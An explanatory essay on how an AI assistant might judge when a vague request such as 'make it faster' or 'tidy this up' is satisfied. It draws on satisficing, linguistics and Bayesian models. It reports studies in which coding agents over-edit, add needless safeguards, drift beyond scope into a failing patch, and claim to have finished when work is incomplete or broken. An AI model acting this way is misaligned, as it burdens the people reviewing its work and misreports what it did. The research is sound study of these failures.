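# How AI assistants should judge when a requested improvement is good enough

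## What a request for improvement leaves unsaid

People often ask an AI assistant to improve something, but they seldom say how much better it should be. Suppose a report page on a company's website takes 8.0 seconds to load, and its owner writes to an assistant, "make it faster". Or suppose a colleague sends over a short memo with the words "tidy this up". Both messages are requests for improvement, meaning instructions to make an existing thing better in some respect, with no stated target.

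Both messages leave open the standard, meaning the level of quality that would satisfy the person asking. The page's owner might be happy with a load time of three seconds, or might have promised a client one second. The colleague might want only the misspellings fixed, or might want the argument put in the right order. The messages also leave open the scope, meaning which parts of the work and what kinds of change the request covers. The owner who wrote "make it faster" hasn't said whether the assistant may drop a chart that is slow to draw, and the colleague who wrote "tidy this up" hasn't said whether it may cut a paragraph.

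Standard and scope vary independently. An owner could want one database query to run as fast as possible but allow no other changes, which is a high standard with a narrow scope. An office manager could want only the glaring misspellings fixed, but in every document in a folder. An assistant can therefore read one correctly and get the other wrong, for instance by reaching the speed the owner wanted through changes the owner would not have allowed.

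*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's published account of how its Claude models should behave, says they should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". It notes that someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want its content changed. It also lists implicit standards that a person might never think to mention, such as keeping a program in its original language.

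A complaint or a question differs from a request for improvement. Under the grading instructions in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), "Why is this slow?" is a request for a diagnosis. An assistant that responds by rewriting the slow function takes a decision away from the owner, who might have disputed the diagnosis or decided the repair wasn't worth the trouble. "Make it faster" gives the assistant permission to act, but doesn't specify the limits of that permission.

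### The slow page in figures

The owner of the page would probably use a coding agent, a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop with little supervision. The agent returns a patch, which is the set of lines it has added, removed or changed. Most programs of any size also have a test suite, a set of automatic checks that run the program and compare what it does with what it should do.

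Suppose the agent measures the page and finds that 6.0 of the 8.0 seconds go on a database query that the page repeats needlessly. Drawing the table takes 1.5 seconds and everything else takes 0.5. The agent could take three steps, each building on the one before. Step A stops the repetition and cuts the query to 0.4 seconds. Step B adds a cache, a stored copy of earlier results that the page can reuse, though readers may see old figures if the copy goes out of date. Step C is a large rewrite.

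| Step | Lines in the patch | Load time afterwards | Time saved by the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any work | – | 8.0 s | – |
| A: stop repeating the query | 12 | 2.4 s | 5.6 s |
| B: add a cache | 40 | 1.4 s | 1.0 s |
| C: large rewrite | 600 | 1.1 s | 0.3 s |

Step A saves nearly half a second for every line changed, Step B saves 0.025 seconds, and Step C saves 0.0005. These numbers are made up, but a study of real programs found a similar drop. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) had coding agents refactor programs (restructure them without changing what they do) ten times in a row, and most of the gain in measured code quality came in the first round. The researchers chose small, clean programs with little left to improve, so the pattern may be weaker in messier code. They also note that people who ask for something like "clean this up" rarely specify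 when to stop.

The table doesn't give one either. An owner who would be content with three seconds wants only Step A. An owner with a limit of a second and a half needs Step B, provided that slightly old figures do no harm. An owner who has promised one second will be disappointed even after 652 lines, and should be told so. The stopping point, when the assistant should end the work and hand it back, differs in each case, although the page, the code and the wording of the request are the same.

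### Good enough and best

Economists faced a version of this problem long before AI assistants existed. The standard theory of choice in the mid-twentieth century described a person who compares every option and takes the best, which economists call maximising. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected that nobody has the information or computing power to do this in a situation of any complexity. He proposed a simpler procedure in which the chooser sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, looks at options one after another, and takes the first satisfactory one. In 1956 he called this satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

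Simon called the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory the aspiration level, a term from psychology. His example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Dividing offers into acceptable and unacceptable ignores that any sensible seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon gave several reasons for doing it anyway. Offers for a house usually arrive one at a time, so a seller who turns down $16,000 may not have a $25,000 offer to take instead. If each extra dollar matters less than the one before, the division may also come close to the seller's real preferences. The procedure also saves a great deal of work. In two chess positions that Simon tried, sixteen further moves allowed about 10^24 legal continuations, but a player who looked only for a clearly won position had to examine fewer than a hundred.

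The reply about diminishing value applies best to the slow page. Going from 8.0 seconds to 2.4 changes how people use the page, while many of them would not notice going from 1.4 to 1.1. The reply about offers that come and go applies less well, because Step B will still be available tomorrow. If anything, this favours stopping early, since an owner who finds 2.4 seconds too slow can still have the cache.

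Few people care about only one quality, and Simon allowed for that. Where an outcome has several components, v₁, v₂ and so on, each has its own aspiration level, kᵢ, and the outcome is satisfactory only if vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i. A surplus on one component can't make up for a shortfall on another. The page's owner has a level for speed, but also one for how fresh the figures must be, and perhaps one for how much new code they are willing to read. Step B makes the page faster but may leave the figures less fresh than the owner requires. If it does, a page that loads in 1.4 seconds is worse by the owner's standards than one that loads in 2.4.

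Aspiration levels also change. Simon's principle is that the level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, though he called this principle vague. A seller who knew the odds of every future offer could calculate the ideal price to hold out for, which equals what he could expect to get by waiting. Real sellers lack that knowledge, so they start high and adjust as offers come in.

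In all of this, the same person searches, has to be satisfied with the result, and bears the burden of searching. A request for improvement splits these roles between the assistant, which searches, and the owner, who holds the aspiration level and has to read whatever comes back. A coding agent can produce another 600 lines in a few minutes. If it set the aspiration level by how easily it can search, it would keep raising the level and reach Step C without anyone having wanted it. Satisficing does not justify the least possible effort either. Cutting 0.2 seconds from the "everything else" part of the page would reduce the total from 8.0 seconds to 7.8, which is unlikely to meet any standard the owner has.

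### Names for going too far and for falling short

Researchers have several names for work that misses the standard or exceeds the scope of a request. One is over-editing, which means changing more of an existing text or program than the request needs. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) use the term for models that rewrite code unrelated to the bug they are fixing. The researchers planted the bugs themselves, so they could measure the excess against a minimal patch, the smallest change known to fix each bug.

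No such patch exists for "make it faster", and a test suite is an imperfect substitute. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) counts part of a patch as unneeded if the tests still pass without it. If the slow page's tests check only that the report shows the right numbers, they will pass without Step A, and the twelve most valuable lines in the patch will count as unneeded. The paper acknowledges this limitation and treats its figures as an upper bound on the true excess. Judging an edit unneeded always depends on some idea of what the person needed, and a test suite covers only the needs that somebody wrote down.

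Overengineering means adding structure, options or safeguards that nobody asked for and the task does not need. For example, an agent might add a check for invalid input to a program whose design already rules such input out. Safeguards are especially easy to overdo because something else could always go wrong. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an older finding from risk management that efforts to reduce a risk have no natural stopping point.

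Scope creep is the gradual spread of work beyond what the person asked for. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a clear example in which the task was to add one option to a function that writes tables in astropy, a software library for astronomers. An agent working alone did this in 24 lines, and its patch passed the hidden tests. In a second set-up, other models questioned the agent's plan as it worked, and one asked what would happen if a user called the reading function separately. The issue had not mentioned reading. The agent handled that case anyway, removed a setting that the existing code relied on, and produced a 32-line patch that failed.

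The opposite error, under-editing, is stopping or leaving parts unchanged before meeting the request. Examples are the 7.8-second page and a memo returned with its commas corrected but its one incomprehensible sentence intact.

### What each error costs

When an assistant does too much, the first problem for the person who asked is the extra time spent reading. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The sample was not representative, but 55% found large or many-file changes difficult to review, and 59% rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), one developer compared code to handwriting, because people read their own much faster than anyone else's. Another lost a lot of time working out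 agent-written code when they wanted to change something as small as a font size.

Unneeded edits also usually change what a program does. Goel and colleagues classed about a tenth of agents' code changes on one widely used set of programming tasks as unneeded, and 89% of the unneeded changes they examined altered the program's behavior, for example by raising or suppressing an error on inputs close to those the tests cover. These changes in behavior are the more serious problem. A reviewer who expects a speed-up looks at speed, and 51% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. The astropy patch was only eight lines longer than the one that worked, so a short patch isn't guaranteed to work either.

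In a study with 20 developers, Luo and colleagues found that unnecessary precautions lowered satisfaction with an agent's work by 1.27 points on a five-point scale.

With the memo, the writer loses authorship. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave student essays to three language models, sometimes telling them to correct only the grammar. One student had written of self-driving cars that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", and that perhaps America was not ready for them. The corrected version said that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason, and it dropped the "perhaps". A colleague who sends out a memo edited in this way puts their name to a claim they did not make. In a separate experiment by the same researchers, people who relied heavily on a model to write an essay were more likely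 to say that the result was not in their own voice.

When an assistant does too little, the need goes unmet, and often the person doesn't find out right away. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said that agents often claim to have finished while parts are missing or broken, and the same share said that agents often over-engineer. Someone who can't read code is even less likely to notice that the work is incomplete. If the assistant returns the page with a load time of 7.8 seconds and says it is now faster, the owner may conclude that the page is just slow and never learn that twelve lines of code would have fixed it.

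If the owner does ask again, they have to read the code again. The interviewed developers felt obliged to go through all of it after each new attempt, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. Three overly cautious changes can therefore take longer to check than one adequate change. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 38% work without an agent when they expect that guiding and correcting it will take more effort than the task itself.

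An assistant in doubt should do less only once it has reached Step A. Between Step A and Step C, an owner who wanted more than 2.4 seconds only has to send another message, whereas an owner who didn't want the rewrite has 640 extra lines to read or throw away. Before Step A, doing less has no benefit, because the twelve lines are quick to check and everyone who opens the page waits 5.6 seconds longer without them. Askell and colleagues take the same view of assistance in general, and write that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'". An assistant that always does less, or always does more, will be wrong for a large share of the people who write "make it faster".

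## What words such as "faster", "tidy" and "better" say about an end point

Only some words for improvement imply an end point. A cleaner can clean a window until no dirt is left, but a web page could in principle always load faster. Linguists have worked out where this difference comes from, mostly using sentences about drying shirts, widening canyons and cooling soup.

### Adjectives and their scales

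A gradable adjective, such as "fast", "clean" or "expensive", applies to things in varying degrees. Kennedy and McNally's *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* (2005) treats such an adjective as a kind of measurement that places each thing at some degree on a scale. A thing counts as expensive, for example, if its degree reaches a threshold.

Adjectives differ in whether their scales have ends. An open scale has no minimum or maximum, a closed scale has both, and some scales have only one. A simple test for a maximum is whether "completely" or "almost" sounds right before the word. A sink can be completely empty and a shirt almost dry, but "completely wide" sounds wrong. By this test, "clean" and "tidy" have a maximum and "fast" has none.

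Adjectives also differ in where the threshold comes from. For "empty" it comes from the scale itself, because an empty thing has nothing in it, while for "expensive" it depends on what the speaker is comparing. In Kennedy and McNally's example, the Mars Pathfinder mission was cheap for a space mission but expensive compared with other things named Pathfinder, such as compasses and mountain bikes.

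A page is "faster" if it loads more quickly than it did before, but whether it is "fast" depends on how it compares with other pages. A page whose load time drops from 8.0 seconds to 5.0 is faster, but most people still wouldn't call it fast.

### Verbs of gradual change

People ask for changes, so the verb in a request matters as much as the adjective. In 1999 the linguists Jennifer Hay, Christopher Kennedy and Beth Levin compared verbs such as "straighten" and "lengthen". Straightening a rope normally ends when the rope is straight, but lengthening it has no such end point.

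Kennedy and Levin, in *Measure of Change* (2008), explain the contrast by a measurement inside the verb. If m is the degree to which a thing has some property, the verb measures the difference between the end of the event and its start:

change = m(end) − m(start)

The verb applies if the change it describes reaches a threshold. The change is measured from the thing's starting state, so the lowest possible threshold is always any change at all. If the adjective the verb is based on has a maximum, reaching it is a second possible threshold. Kennedy, in *The composition of incremental change* (2012), suggests that listeners assume the maximum by default because it makes the stronger claim.

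Two of Kennedy's examples show the difference. "The shirt dried, but it didn't become dry" is jarring, because the listener has already assumed that the shirt ended up dry. "The canyon is widening, but it hasn't widened" is a contradiction, because even an inch of widening means it has widened. The assumption about the shirt is only a default, though, and is easy to override. For example, a shirt can dry on the line for a few minutes before rain soaks it again.

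A speaker can supply the missing end point by naming an amount. "The canyon widened 30 kilometers" means that it became 30 kilometers wider than before, so its total width could be anything above 30 kilometers. Similarly, for the slow page, "make it three seconds faster" means going from 8.0 seconds to 5.0, while "get it down to three seconds" means reaching 3.0. Step A, the twelve-line repair that brings the page to 2.4 seconds, would satisfy either request, but on a page that is harder to speed up, the wording could determine whether the work is finished.

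### Whether an end point needs a maximum

The sentence "The soup cooled in ten minutes" is a problem for Kennedy and Levin's account. It describes an event that ended, but it doesn't mean that the soup reached the lowest possible temperature. Kennedy and Levin answer that convention has attached a particular temperature to the verb "cool".

McNally (2017), in *On the scalar properties and telicity of degree achievements*, replies that too many verbs behave like this for convention to explain them all. One of her examples is a character in a novel who "finished sharpening her pencil". Another comes from instructions for home winemakers, who are to add sugar until they like the taste, then try the wine again once they have finished sweetening it. Sharpness and sweetness have no maximum, and no convention sets how sweet a wine must be. McNally concludes that a verb can have an end point whenever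 people can clearly identify the level that counts, and a maximum is just one of the easiest levels to identify.

Kearns argued in 2007 that the end point of a verb like "darken" is when the thing first counts as dark, which may be well short of maximum darkness. Her example is a sky that darkened in an hour but wasn't completely dark.

Requests for improvement fit McNally's view better. The person sharpening the pencil knows what she wants to write with it, and the winemaker knows what they like. "Have you finished speeding up the page?" is a sensible question in an office where every page has to load within two seconds, but it is hard to answer in an office with no such rule. An assistant therefore can't find the end point from the verb alone.

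With some verbs, the object determines when the action is complete. Eating ten dumplings ends when none are left, and proofreading a memo ends at its last line. Even then, the action may not have to cover the whole object. *Non-maximal telicity in English incremental theme predicates* analyses sentences of this kind that are true once a large enough part of the object has undergone the change.

"Clean the kitchen" combines the two kinds of measurement, because a person can clean more of the kitchen or clean each part more thoroughly. McNally similarly distinguishes how dark a sky is from how much of it is dark. A colleague who writes "tidy this up" might get back a memo with one perfect page and two untouched ones, or a memo with light corrections throughout.

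### Six common requests

The table below applies these ideas to six verbs that people often use with assistants. The theory fits "clean", "tidy" and "shorten" most directly, since each is based on an adjective. McNally leaves "improve" out of her study because it is not based on one, although the linguist David Dowty included it when he named this class of verbs in 1979.

| Verb | End point by default | Least change that literally counts | What the verb leaves open |
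|---|---|---|---|
| speed up | None | Any time saved | How much time to save |
| shorten | None | One word cut | How much to cut, and which parts |
| clean | No dirt left | All the dirt removed | What counts as dirt |
| tidy | Nothing out of place | Everything put in order | What the right order is |
| fix | The fault is gone | The fault removed | Which faults to include |
| improve | None | Any gain in some quality | Which quality, and how much |

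"Shorten", unlike "clean", doesn't imply an end point. "Completely short" sounds as odd as "completely wide", and although a text can't have fewer than zero words, nobody who asks for a shorter memo wants all the words removed.

"Fix" resembles "awaken", another verb that McNally discusses. "The baby awoke" can't mean that a baby who was already awake became more so. An agent that makes a program crash once a week instead of once a day has improved the program, but most people wouldn't say that it had fixed the crash.

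The end points of "clean" and "tidy" are also unclear when people disagree about what counts as a mess. Most people would agree on where the dirt is on a window, but two programmers may disagree about the same code. One may want to split up a long function, while the other prefers to keep the whole calculation in one place. The phrase "clean up this code" implies an end point, but if they can't agree on what needs cleaning, it hardly helps them decide when the work is done.

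"Better" has this problem most severely because it doesn't identify a single quality. "Faster" at least refers to speed, even if the owner and the agent still have to settle whether they mean the first visit to the page or later ones. Suppose the colleague's memo has 400 words and an assistant produces two new versions. One has 250 words but leaves out the reason for a delay. The other has 450 words and explains the delay fully. The first is better as a quick read and the second is better as a record. The word "better" doesn't specify which of these the colleague wants, and the assistant has to know that before asking how much better the memo should be.

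### Why one millisecond is not enough

Suppose the agent deletes a stray instruction and the page now loads in 7.999 seconds instead of 8.000. The page is faster, so the agent has literally done what the owner asked. No owner would accept this, but the meaning of "faster" doesn't explain why.

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher H. P. Grice argued that conversation is normally cooperative, and that each person expects the other's contributions to suit their common purpose. He broke this expectation down into maxims, which include giving as much information as the purpose requires but no more (quantity) and being relevant (relation). Listeners assume that speakers are following these maxims, so they can work out what speakers mean but don't say.

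The owner of the page presumably wrote because waiting 8.0 seconds was a nuisance, and so wants a gain that somebody using the page would notice. This rules out 7.999 seconds but doesn't settle whether the owner wants 3.0 or 1.0. To judge that, the assistant needs to know what the page is for.

Grice stated his maxims as if people talked only to exchange information. He called this too narrow and said that the scheme also needed to cover directing the actions of others. He applied the maxims outside conversation too, and his example for quantity is someone helping him to mend a car. If he needs four screws, he expects the helper to hand him four, "rather than two or six".

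In this example Grice *needs* four screws, and he doesn't mention having asked for four. The right amount of help depends on the job, whatever words he used. By that measure, a 7.8-second page is too little help, like two screws, and for an owner who would be content with three seconds, the 600-line rewrite in Step C is too much, like six. But a helper can count the empty holes in the car, whereas nothing in the code of a slow page shows how fast its owner needs it to be.

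In the example for relation, someone mixing a cake doesn't expect a helper to hand over a good book, or even an oven cloth, although the cloth might be welcome later. Similarly, the owner may need the cache in Step B if the page gets many more visitors next year, but that doesn't make it part of the job today.

Grice had doubts about the maxim against saying too much, since an overlong answer might only waste time. He then offered two reasons to keep it. Extra information can raise side issues, and it can mislead listeners who assume it has a point. Both reasons apply to patches. A reviewer who finds a new check for negative numbers in a patch meant to speed up a page will wonder whether negative numbers have caused trouble. If the agent added the check for no reason, the reviewer may spend half an hour looking for a problem that never existed.

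### Why "clean" does not mean every speck

By Grice's reasoning, someone who asks for "faster" wants more than the word literally requires. "Clean" has to be read less strictly than its literal meaning, which is completely free of dirt. A person who asks for a clean kitchen is usually satisfied even if there is a crumb behind the toaster.

Lasersohn's *Pragmatic halos* (1999) starts from the fact that people often say things that aren't strictly true but are close enough for practical purposes. In Lauer's examples from *On the Pragmatics of Pragmatic Slack*, a speaker can say without blame that Mary was here by three when she arrived at 3:02, or that five hundred people came to a rally when 489 did.

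In Lasersohn's account, each expression has a strict meaning surrounded by a "halo" of other meanings that differ from it only in ways that don't matter at the moment. The halo of "three o'clock" includes 2:58 and 3:02. Certain words show how much looseness the speaker allows, and "exactly", "all" and "perfectly" reduce it, including in requests. A memo with one small typo left may pass if the colleague wrote "fix the typos", but not if the colleague wrote "fix all the typos".

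A rival explanation is that loose words have several meanings, so that "nine o'clock" can mean either the moment itself or the ten minutes around it. *The Dynamics of Loose Talk* notes that this would require further meanings for wider and narrower intervals, and a meaning of "empty" that allows some leftovers. Under either explanation, an assistant would still have to work out how much looseness the person allows.

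Neither explanation specifies how wide the halo should be. Lauer observes that Lasersohn did not discuss how speakers and listeners use this looseness in practice. The width varies with the situation. Someone cleaning a kitchen before friends come to dinner can leave the crumb behind the toaster, but someone cleaning a bench for a laboratory experiment may not be able to leave anything. The same is true of numbers. If the owner says "get it down to a second", the 1.1 seconds that Step C achieves might be close enough, but not if the owner has signed a contract that sets a limit of one second.

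An assistant that took every request literally would therefore stop too early or too late, depending on the wording. It would stop after saving a millisecond if asked to make a page faster, and a request to clean a kitchen would keep it scrubbing long after most people would consider the room clean.

### Estimating the threshold

*Adjectival Vagueness in a Bayesian Model of Interpretation* (Lassiter and Goodman, 2017) gives a mathematical account of how a listener might work out what a speaker means by a word like "tall". The listener knows neither the height of the person being described nor the threshold for "tall", so they estimate both together by asking which combinations would have led a sensible speaker to choose that word.

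The same model works for a colleague who says "the page is fast". Call the page's speed d and the threshold θ. The first part of the model is a simple listener, L₀, who knows the threshold and rules out every speed that falls short of it. The second part is a speaker, S, who knows the page's speed and picks an utterance u that would help this listener without costing too much effort:

S(u | d, θ) ∝ exp(α × [ln L₀(d | u, θ) − C(u)])

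Here C(u) is the effort of saying u, and α is how strongly the speaker favours the more useful option. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". The third part is the real listener, L, who reasons backwards from the speaker's choice:

L(d, θ | u) ∝ P(d) × P(θ) × S(u | d, θ)

P(d) is how common each speed is, and P(θ) is how likely each threshold seemed beforehand. Lassiter and Goodman treat all thresholds as equally likely at the start.

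Suppose that half the pages on a company's website load in 8 seconds, a quarter in 3 seconds and a quarter in 1 second. The speaker either calls a page fast or stays silent. Let α be 2, and let speaking carry a penalty of 0.69 and silence none. The penalty halves the appeal of speaking before α squares it. If the threshold for "fast" were 8 seconds, every page would qualify and the word would carry no information, so the speaker would use it only 20% of the time. With a threshold of 3 seconds, the speaker would call 50% of the qualifying pages fast, and with a threshold of 1 second, 80%.

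The listener multiplies these figures by how common each speed is. An 8-second page counts as fast only under the loosest threshold, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. A 3-second page counts as fast under two thresholds, which gives 0.25 × (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.175. A 1-second page counts as fast under all three, which gives 0.25 × (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8) = 0.375. Dividing each result by their total, 0.65, gives the probabilities in the third column.

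| Loading time | Probability before the remark | Probability after "the page is fast" | Probability that the threshold is here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 s | 50% | 15% | 31% |
| 3 s | 25% | 27% | 38% |
| 1 s | 25% | 58% | 31% |

The middle threshold is the most likely, because a very loose one would make the remark true of every page but pointless, and a very strict one would make it informative but true of few pages. If the same percentages applied to pages that load in 800, 300 and 100 milliseconds, the most likely threshold would be 300 milliseconds instead of 3 seconds. The model can therefore explain why the threshold for "fast" shifts between settings while the meaning of the word stays the same. Lassiter and Goodman also use it to explain words such as "empty". When many things are exactly at the end of a scale, the likely threshold moves toward that end.

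The results depend a good deal on the input numbers. Without a penalty for speaking in this example, the loosest threshold would become the most likely, at 44%. A modeller can often find settings that give a sensible answer, so a good fit with human judgments is weaker evidence than it first appears.

The model also works for "make it faster" if the unknown quantity is how large a gain the owner wants. Writing a message takes some effort, and people rarely make that effort to save one millisecond, so the model assigns very small gains a low probability. This is Grice's argument in numerical form. But P(d) would now have to describe what owners of slow pages want, which is much harder to find out than how fast their pages are.

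In *Evaluating Statistical Language Models as Pragmatic Reasoners* (2023), Benjamin Lipkin, Lionel Wong and colleagues tested whether language models make estimates of this kind by telling them how strength varied in a group and asking what "strong" would then mean. The models' estimates shifted with the context much as people's did, but they had difficulty with negated sentences. Those models are now several generations old, and the test concerned descriptions of people, so it is weak evidence of how a current assistant would interpret "make it stronger".

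### From statements to requests

Nearly all of this theory concerns statements, which are true or false, but "make it faster" is a command and is neither. Paul Portner, in *The Semantics of Imperatives within a Theory of Clause Types* (2004), proposed that a command adds an item to the listener's to-do list, and that a cooperative listener tries to complete as many items as possible. This explains how a command can guide action without being true. It doesn't supply the missing end point, because an agent could cross off "make the page faster" after cutting the load time by a millisecond.

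Cleo Condoravdi and Sven Lauer, in *Imperatives: Meaning and Illocutionary Force* (2012), argued instead that a speaker who uses an imperative commits to a preference. "Make it faster" commits the owner to preferring that the assistant make the page faster. One advantage of this view is that it covers imperatives that aren't instructions, such as "Get well soon!", which nobody can complete as an item on a to-do list.

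The second view is more useful to an assistant. People have many preferences at once, and the owner who wants a faster page presumably still wants the right figures on it. An assistant can also consider which of several faster pages the owner would prefer, whereas a to-do list records only whether the agent has completed the item. However, Condoravdi and Lauer weren't writing about degrees of improvement, and their account doesn't include a way to calculate how fast is fast enough.

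Unlike a statement, a request also creates more work for the speaker when the listener interprets it strongly. A listener who hears that the shirt dried and assumes it is completely dry learns more from the sentence without any extra effort. But an assistant that gives "tidy this up" its strongest interpretation makes more changes, and the colleague has to read them all. The preference for the maximum that Kennedy describes in statements is therefore a weaker guide to what the colleague wants from the memo.

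## Inferring the standard from context, and when to ask

A request to "make it faster" doesn't specify how fast, so the assistant has to infer a target from the situation. Suppose the owner of a web page is deciding whether to keep a report online or go back to e-mailing it as a spreadsheet. If readers will tolerate a three-second wait, a load time of 2.4 seconds is fast enough to keep the report online, and reducing it to 1.1 seconds wouldn't change the decision.

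### Why the purpose fixes the standard

Van Rooy (2003) argues in *Questioning to resolve decision problems* that people ask questions because they have something to decide, and that an answer is good enough when it settles the decision. If someone asks where you live and only has to choose between Amsterdam and Utrecht, "in Amsterdam" is a full answer. If they have to choose between the east and west of Amsterdam, they need "in Amsterdam West".

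For Van Rooy, a decision problem consists of the actions a person could take, how good each action would be in each possible state of the world, and how likely the person thinks each state is. Information resolves the problem if learning it leaves one action at least as good as every other in all the states that remain possible.

More information can make an answer worse. Suppose a traveller wants an Italian newspaper, and both the station and the palace sell them. "At the station" tells the traveller where to get one. Adding the palace would make the answer more complete, but it would take more effort to process and wouldn't further help the traveller get a newspaper. Van Rooy therefore ranks the shorter answer higher.

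Van Rooy wrote about answers, but the idea also applies to repairs. A faster page is good enough when its owner can go ahead with whatever the slow page was holding up.

The purpose also explains why identical words can call for different standards. In an example that van Rooy takes from the linguist Jonathan Ginzburg, a flight attendant asks a passenger stepping off a plane whether she knows where she is. She says "Helsinki", and the attendant is satisfied. If she gives a taxi driver the same answer while stepping out of the taxi, the driver concludes that she is lost.

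For some requests, no decision depends on the result. An owner who just finds the page annoying may gain a little from every tenth of a second saved, without the annoyance ever fully ending. The assistant can then infer from the purpose that faster is better, but not how fast is good enough, so when to stop depends on what each further gain would require.

### Inferring a goal from words and actions

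People rarely explain their purpose in full, so an assistant often has to work it out. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents an assistant that does this from what a person does as well as what they say. It uses inverse planning, which looks for the goal that best explains a person's actions.

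Their main test was a puzzle on a grid with four coloured gems, many of them behind locked doors. The person wants one of the gems, takes some steps, and then gives an instruction such as "Can you pass me the red key?", perhaps when there are three red keys. For each gem, the assistant works out a sensible joint plan for the two of them and checks how well that plan predicts the person's steps and words. In simplified form:

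P(goal | steps, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(steps | goal) × P(words | goal)

The first term on the right is how likely each goal seemed beforehand. The other two are how likely a person with that goal would be to take those steps and to say those words. The assistant assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the more efficient plan, and it uses a language model to estimate which instructions people would give with each plan.

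The assistant gave the right gem an average probability of 0.74 when it had both words and steps as evidence. With words alone it gave 0.55, and with steps alone 0.31, only slightly better than the 0.25 expected from guessing among four gems. Human participants averaged 0.67. In a second set of tests, on household tasks, the assistant averaged 0.63 with both, 0.37 with words alone and 0.25 with actions alone.

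Sometimes the assistant was right to do more than the person had asked, because taking the request literally would have meant stopping too early. In one puzzle, the person asks for a red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and the assistant fetches both. In a household task, the person puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to infer that three of each are needed.

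The assistant could also help while still unsure of the goal. When asked to unlock a red door when there were two, it chose the one that led to both the blue and the green gem. Step A on the slow page, the twelve-line repair, is a similar choice because it is useful whether the owner wants the page to load in three seconds or one and a half.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that an assistant that hasn't moved yet might treat its own inaction as part of the person's plan, and conclude that the person must want something that requires no help. A coding agent would make a similar mistake if it added a cache to one page and later took that cache as a sign that the owner likes caches.

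Their assistant couldn't ask questions, and it could consider every possible goal because there were few of them. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2026) relaxes both limits. Its assistant can ask questions, and it uses a language model to propose a handful of possible intentions in plain language and weigh each against the conversation. The paper tests this on cooking tasks in which the user has unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, the assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions in this setting satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

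### Evidence about the standard

An assistant asked to speed up a web page can usually look beyond the message to judge how fast is fast enough. The best evidence is a stated target, which may be in the message, a contract, the project's documentation or a test that fails when the page takes too long. The assistant should still check what the target means, since "under two seconds" could mean on the office network or on a phone with a poor signal.

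The complaint behind a request often helps the assistant infer what would be good enough. If a website's owner asks for a faster page because "visitors give up waiting", the owner will probably be satisfied when visitors stop leaving. "It's slower than it was last month" makes last month's load time the natural standard, and the assistant may be able to find that figure in the server's records. "It times out on my phone" suggests that the page has to load within a fixed time limit.

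If the complaint gives no figure, an assistant can consider which delays people notice. Jakob Nielsen's *Usability Engineering* (1993) gives a widely used rule of thumb that a response within 0.1 seconds feels instant, a response within one second doesn't interrupt a person's train of thought, and ten seconds is about as long as people will keep their attention on a screen. The page takes 8.0 seconds, close to the ten-second limit, which helps explain the complaint. But none of the three steps gets it under one second, so the assistant can't use the rule to decide whether to stop at 2.4 seconds or continue to 1.4.

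Comparable parts of the same project give a more local standard. If the site's other reports load in about two seconds and the owner has complained only about this one, two seconds is probably acceptable. But the owner may dislike all of them and have started with the worst.

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents can do with existing material. They built 100 tasks from real freelance jobs on Upwork and gave agents an incomplete request and some project files. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks when it couldn't question the client, 49% when it could question a simulated client before starting, and 75% when it had the full requirements. These jobs were for new software, and the tests depended on details such as the exact form of the output, so an agent can probably learn more from existing files when the request is to speed up a page that already works.

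Earlier corrections by the same person are more specific. An owner who rejected a cache last month because the figures had to be current has already given a reason that bears on Step B. Unexplained choices are harder to interpret. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, gave models a record of five flights that a person had chosen and asked which of three new flights the same person would prefer. Each flight had eight features, including price, airline and number of stops, so a person who took the cheapest flight might have chosen it because it had no stops. The models could ask questions to find out. Similarly, an owner who accepted a 40-line patch without comment may have liked it or may not have read it.

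### Three standards for the slow page

Suppose the assistant thinks the owner could have one of three standards: under 3 seconds, under 1.5 seconds, or as fast as possible. Based on similar requests, it assigns them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It then reads an earlier message in which the owner says visitors give up waiting.

The assistant has to estimate how often owners with each standard would make that remark. Suppose half of those who want under 3 seconds would, because they mainly worry about very long waits. Suppose 30% of those who want under 1.5 seconds would, and 10% of those who want the page as fast as possible, who would more often mention a competitor's site. To get the new probabilities, the assistant multiplies each starting probability by the matching figure, then divides each product by their sum, here 0.40, as in the calculation that gave the threshold for "fast".

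| Standard | Probability before the remark | Chance of making the remark | Product | Probability after the remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 s | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Under 1.5 s | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.225 |
| As fast as possible | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.025 |

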